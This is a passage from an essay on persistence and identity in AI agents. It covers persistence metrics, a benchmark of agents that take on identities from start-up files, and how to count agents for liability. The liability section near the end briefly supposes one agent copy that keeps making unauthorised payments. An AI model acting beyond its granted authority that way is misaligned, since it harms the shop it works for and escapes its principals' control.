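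The gap between weak and strong persistence can be as large as possible. Suppose the assistant's role is active only at odd-numbered steps and its rule only at even-numbered ones. Every window of two steps contains both, so weak persistence is 1, but they are never active together, so strong persistence is 0. The assistant would pass any test of its role and its rule separately, but fail any task that needed both for one decision. A high weak score therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can act on both together. The paper doesn't measure how often real agents are like this.

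Even strong persistence may not be enough. It requires the parts to be active together at some step in each window, but the agent may make its decision at a different step. For example, if the role and rule are both active only at even steps and the agent invests at odd steps, it still gets a perfect strong persistence score with a two-step window. A tester could avoid this by using one-step windows and counting only the steps at which the agent decides. As Perrier and Bennett acknowledge, the model may also ignore text in its context, so having the parts active together allows the agent to act on them but does not ensure that it will.

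*Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026), a benchmark paper published in September 2026, reports a related gap in newer models. Zhao and Zhao wrote sixteen fictional identities, each with a name, a "direct parent" (the agent it supposedly descended from), a mission, values and rules about who may change it. They put each identity in a start-up file for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and ran 32 tests on every combination of identity and version, which produced 1,536 responses. Each test began a new conversation, so the agent could get its identity only from its stored files.

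In one test, each agent had to describe itself in four sentences, covering who it was, where it came from, what it was there to do and how it addressed its collaborator. The table shows how many of the 48 agents included each item.

| Item | When asked for it directly | In the self-portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's name | 48 | 14 |
| Direct parent | 48 | 1 |
| Form of address for its collaborator | 48 | 42 |

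The agents had not lost the information. They may have understood the request differently, since a person asked where she comes from is more likely to name a town than her mother. A follow-up with eight identities supports this reading. When the prompt named the three items, the number of self-portraits that contained all three rose from none to seven. Part of the problem with the agent's name was that the software it ran on had a competing label, which 39 of the 48 self-portraits mentioned. Changing that label in the start-up files raised the share of agents that gave their full name from one in eight to seven in eight.

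The benchmark also tests conduct, for example by asking an agent to choose between two lawful actions that its stated values rank differently. Scores on these tests depend on the grader. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored the same responses an average of 12.5 percentage points lower than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did. Zhao and Zhao collected only one response per test from each combination, used a single company's models, and didn't follow any agent through an actual change of model. Their results show how faithfully a new agent takes on an identity from a file, which falls short of showing that one agent has lasted.

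### Counting agents

If persistence is a condition of agency, people who apply it need to be able to count agents. Suppose the shop now runs ten copies of its letter-answering agent, all using one model and one memory file. There are ten agents if we count running programs, and one if we count models or memories. If five of the copies then switch to a second shared memory file, there are two memories but still ten programs. The position paper likewise describes it as unclear whether agents that share a model but have partly overlapping memories are several agents or several views of one.

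This problem arose with other software before it arose with language models. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a 1990s program that maintained a computer's files. One part moved through the directories, another compressed files, a third made backups, and a fourth paused the program when the computer was busy. Each part met their definition of an agent, so they counted Sumpy as both one agent and a system of several. Counting it both ways did no harm because nobody needed to hold Sumpy responsible for anything.

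The number of agents matters when deciding who is to blame for harm. *How to Count AIs*, a law article on liability for AI agents, starts from the problem that nobody can be held responsible for harm done by an AI agent until someone establishes which agent did it. Part of this problem can be solved without a theory of identity. As Foster points out, an agent usually acts under authority from a person or an organisation, and a record of who granted that authority would lead back to them whether the shop has one agent or ten. If one of the ten keeps making payments it shouldn't, the shop can cancel that agent's password for the bank account without deciding whether it is the original agent.
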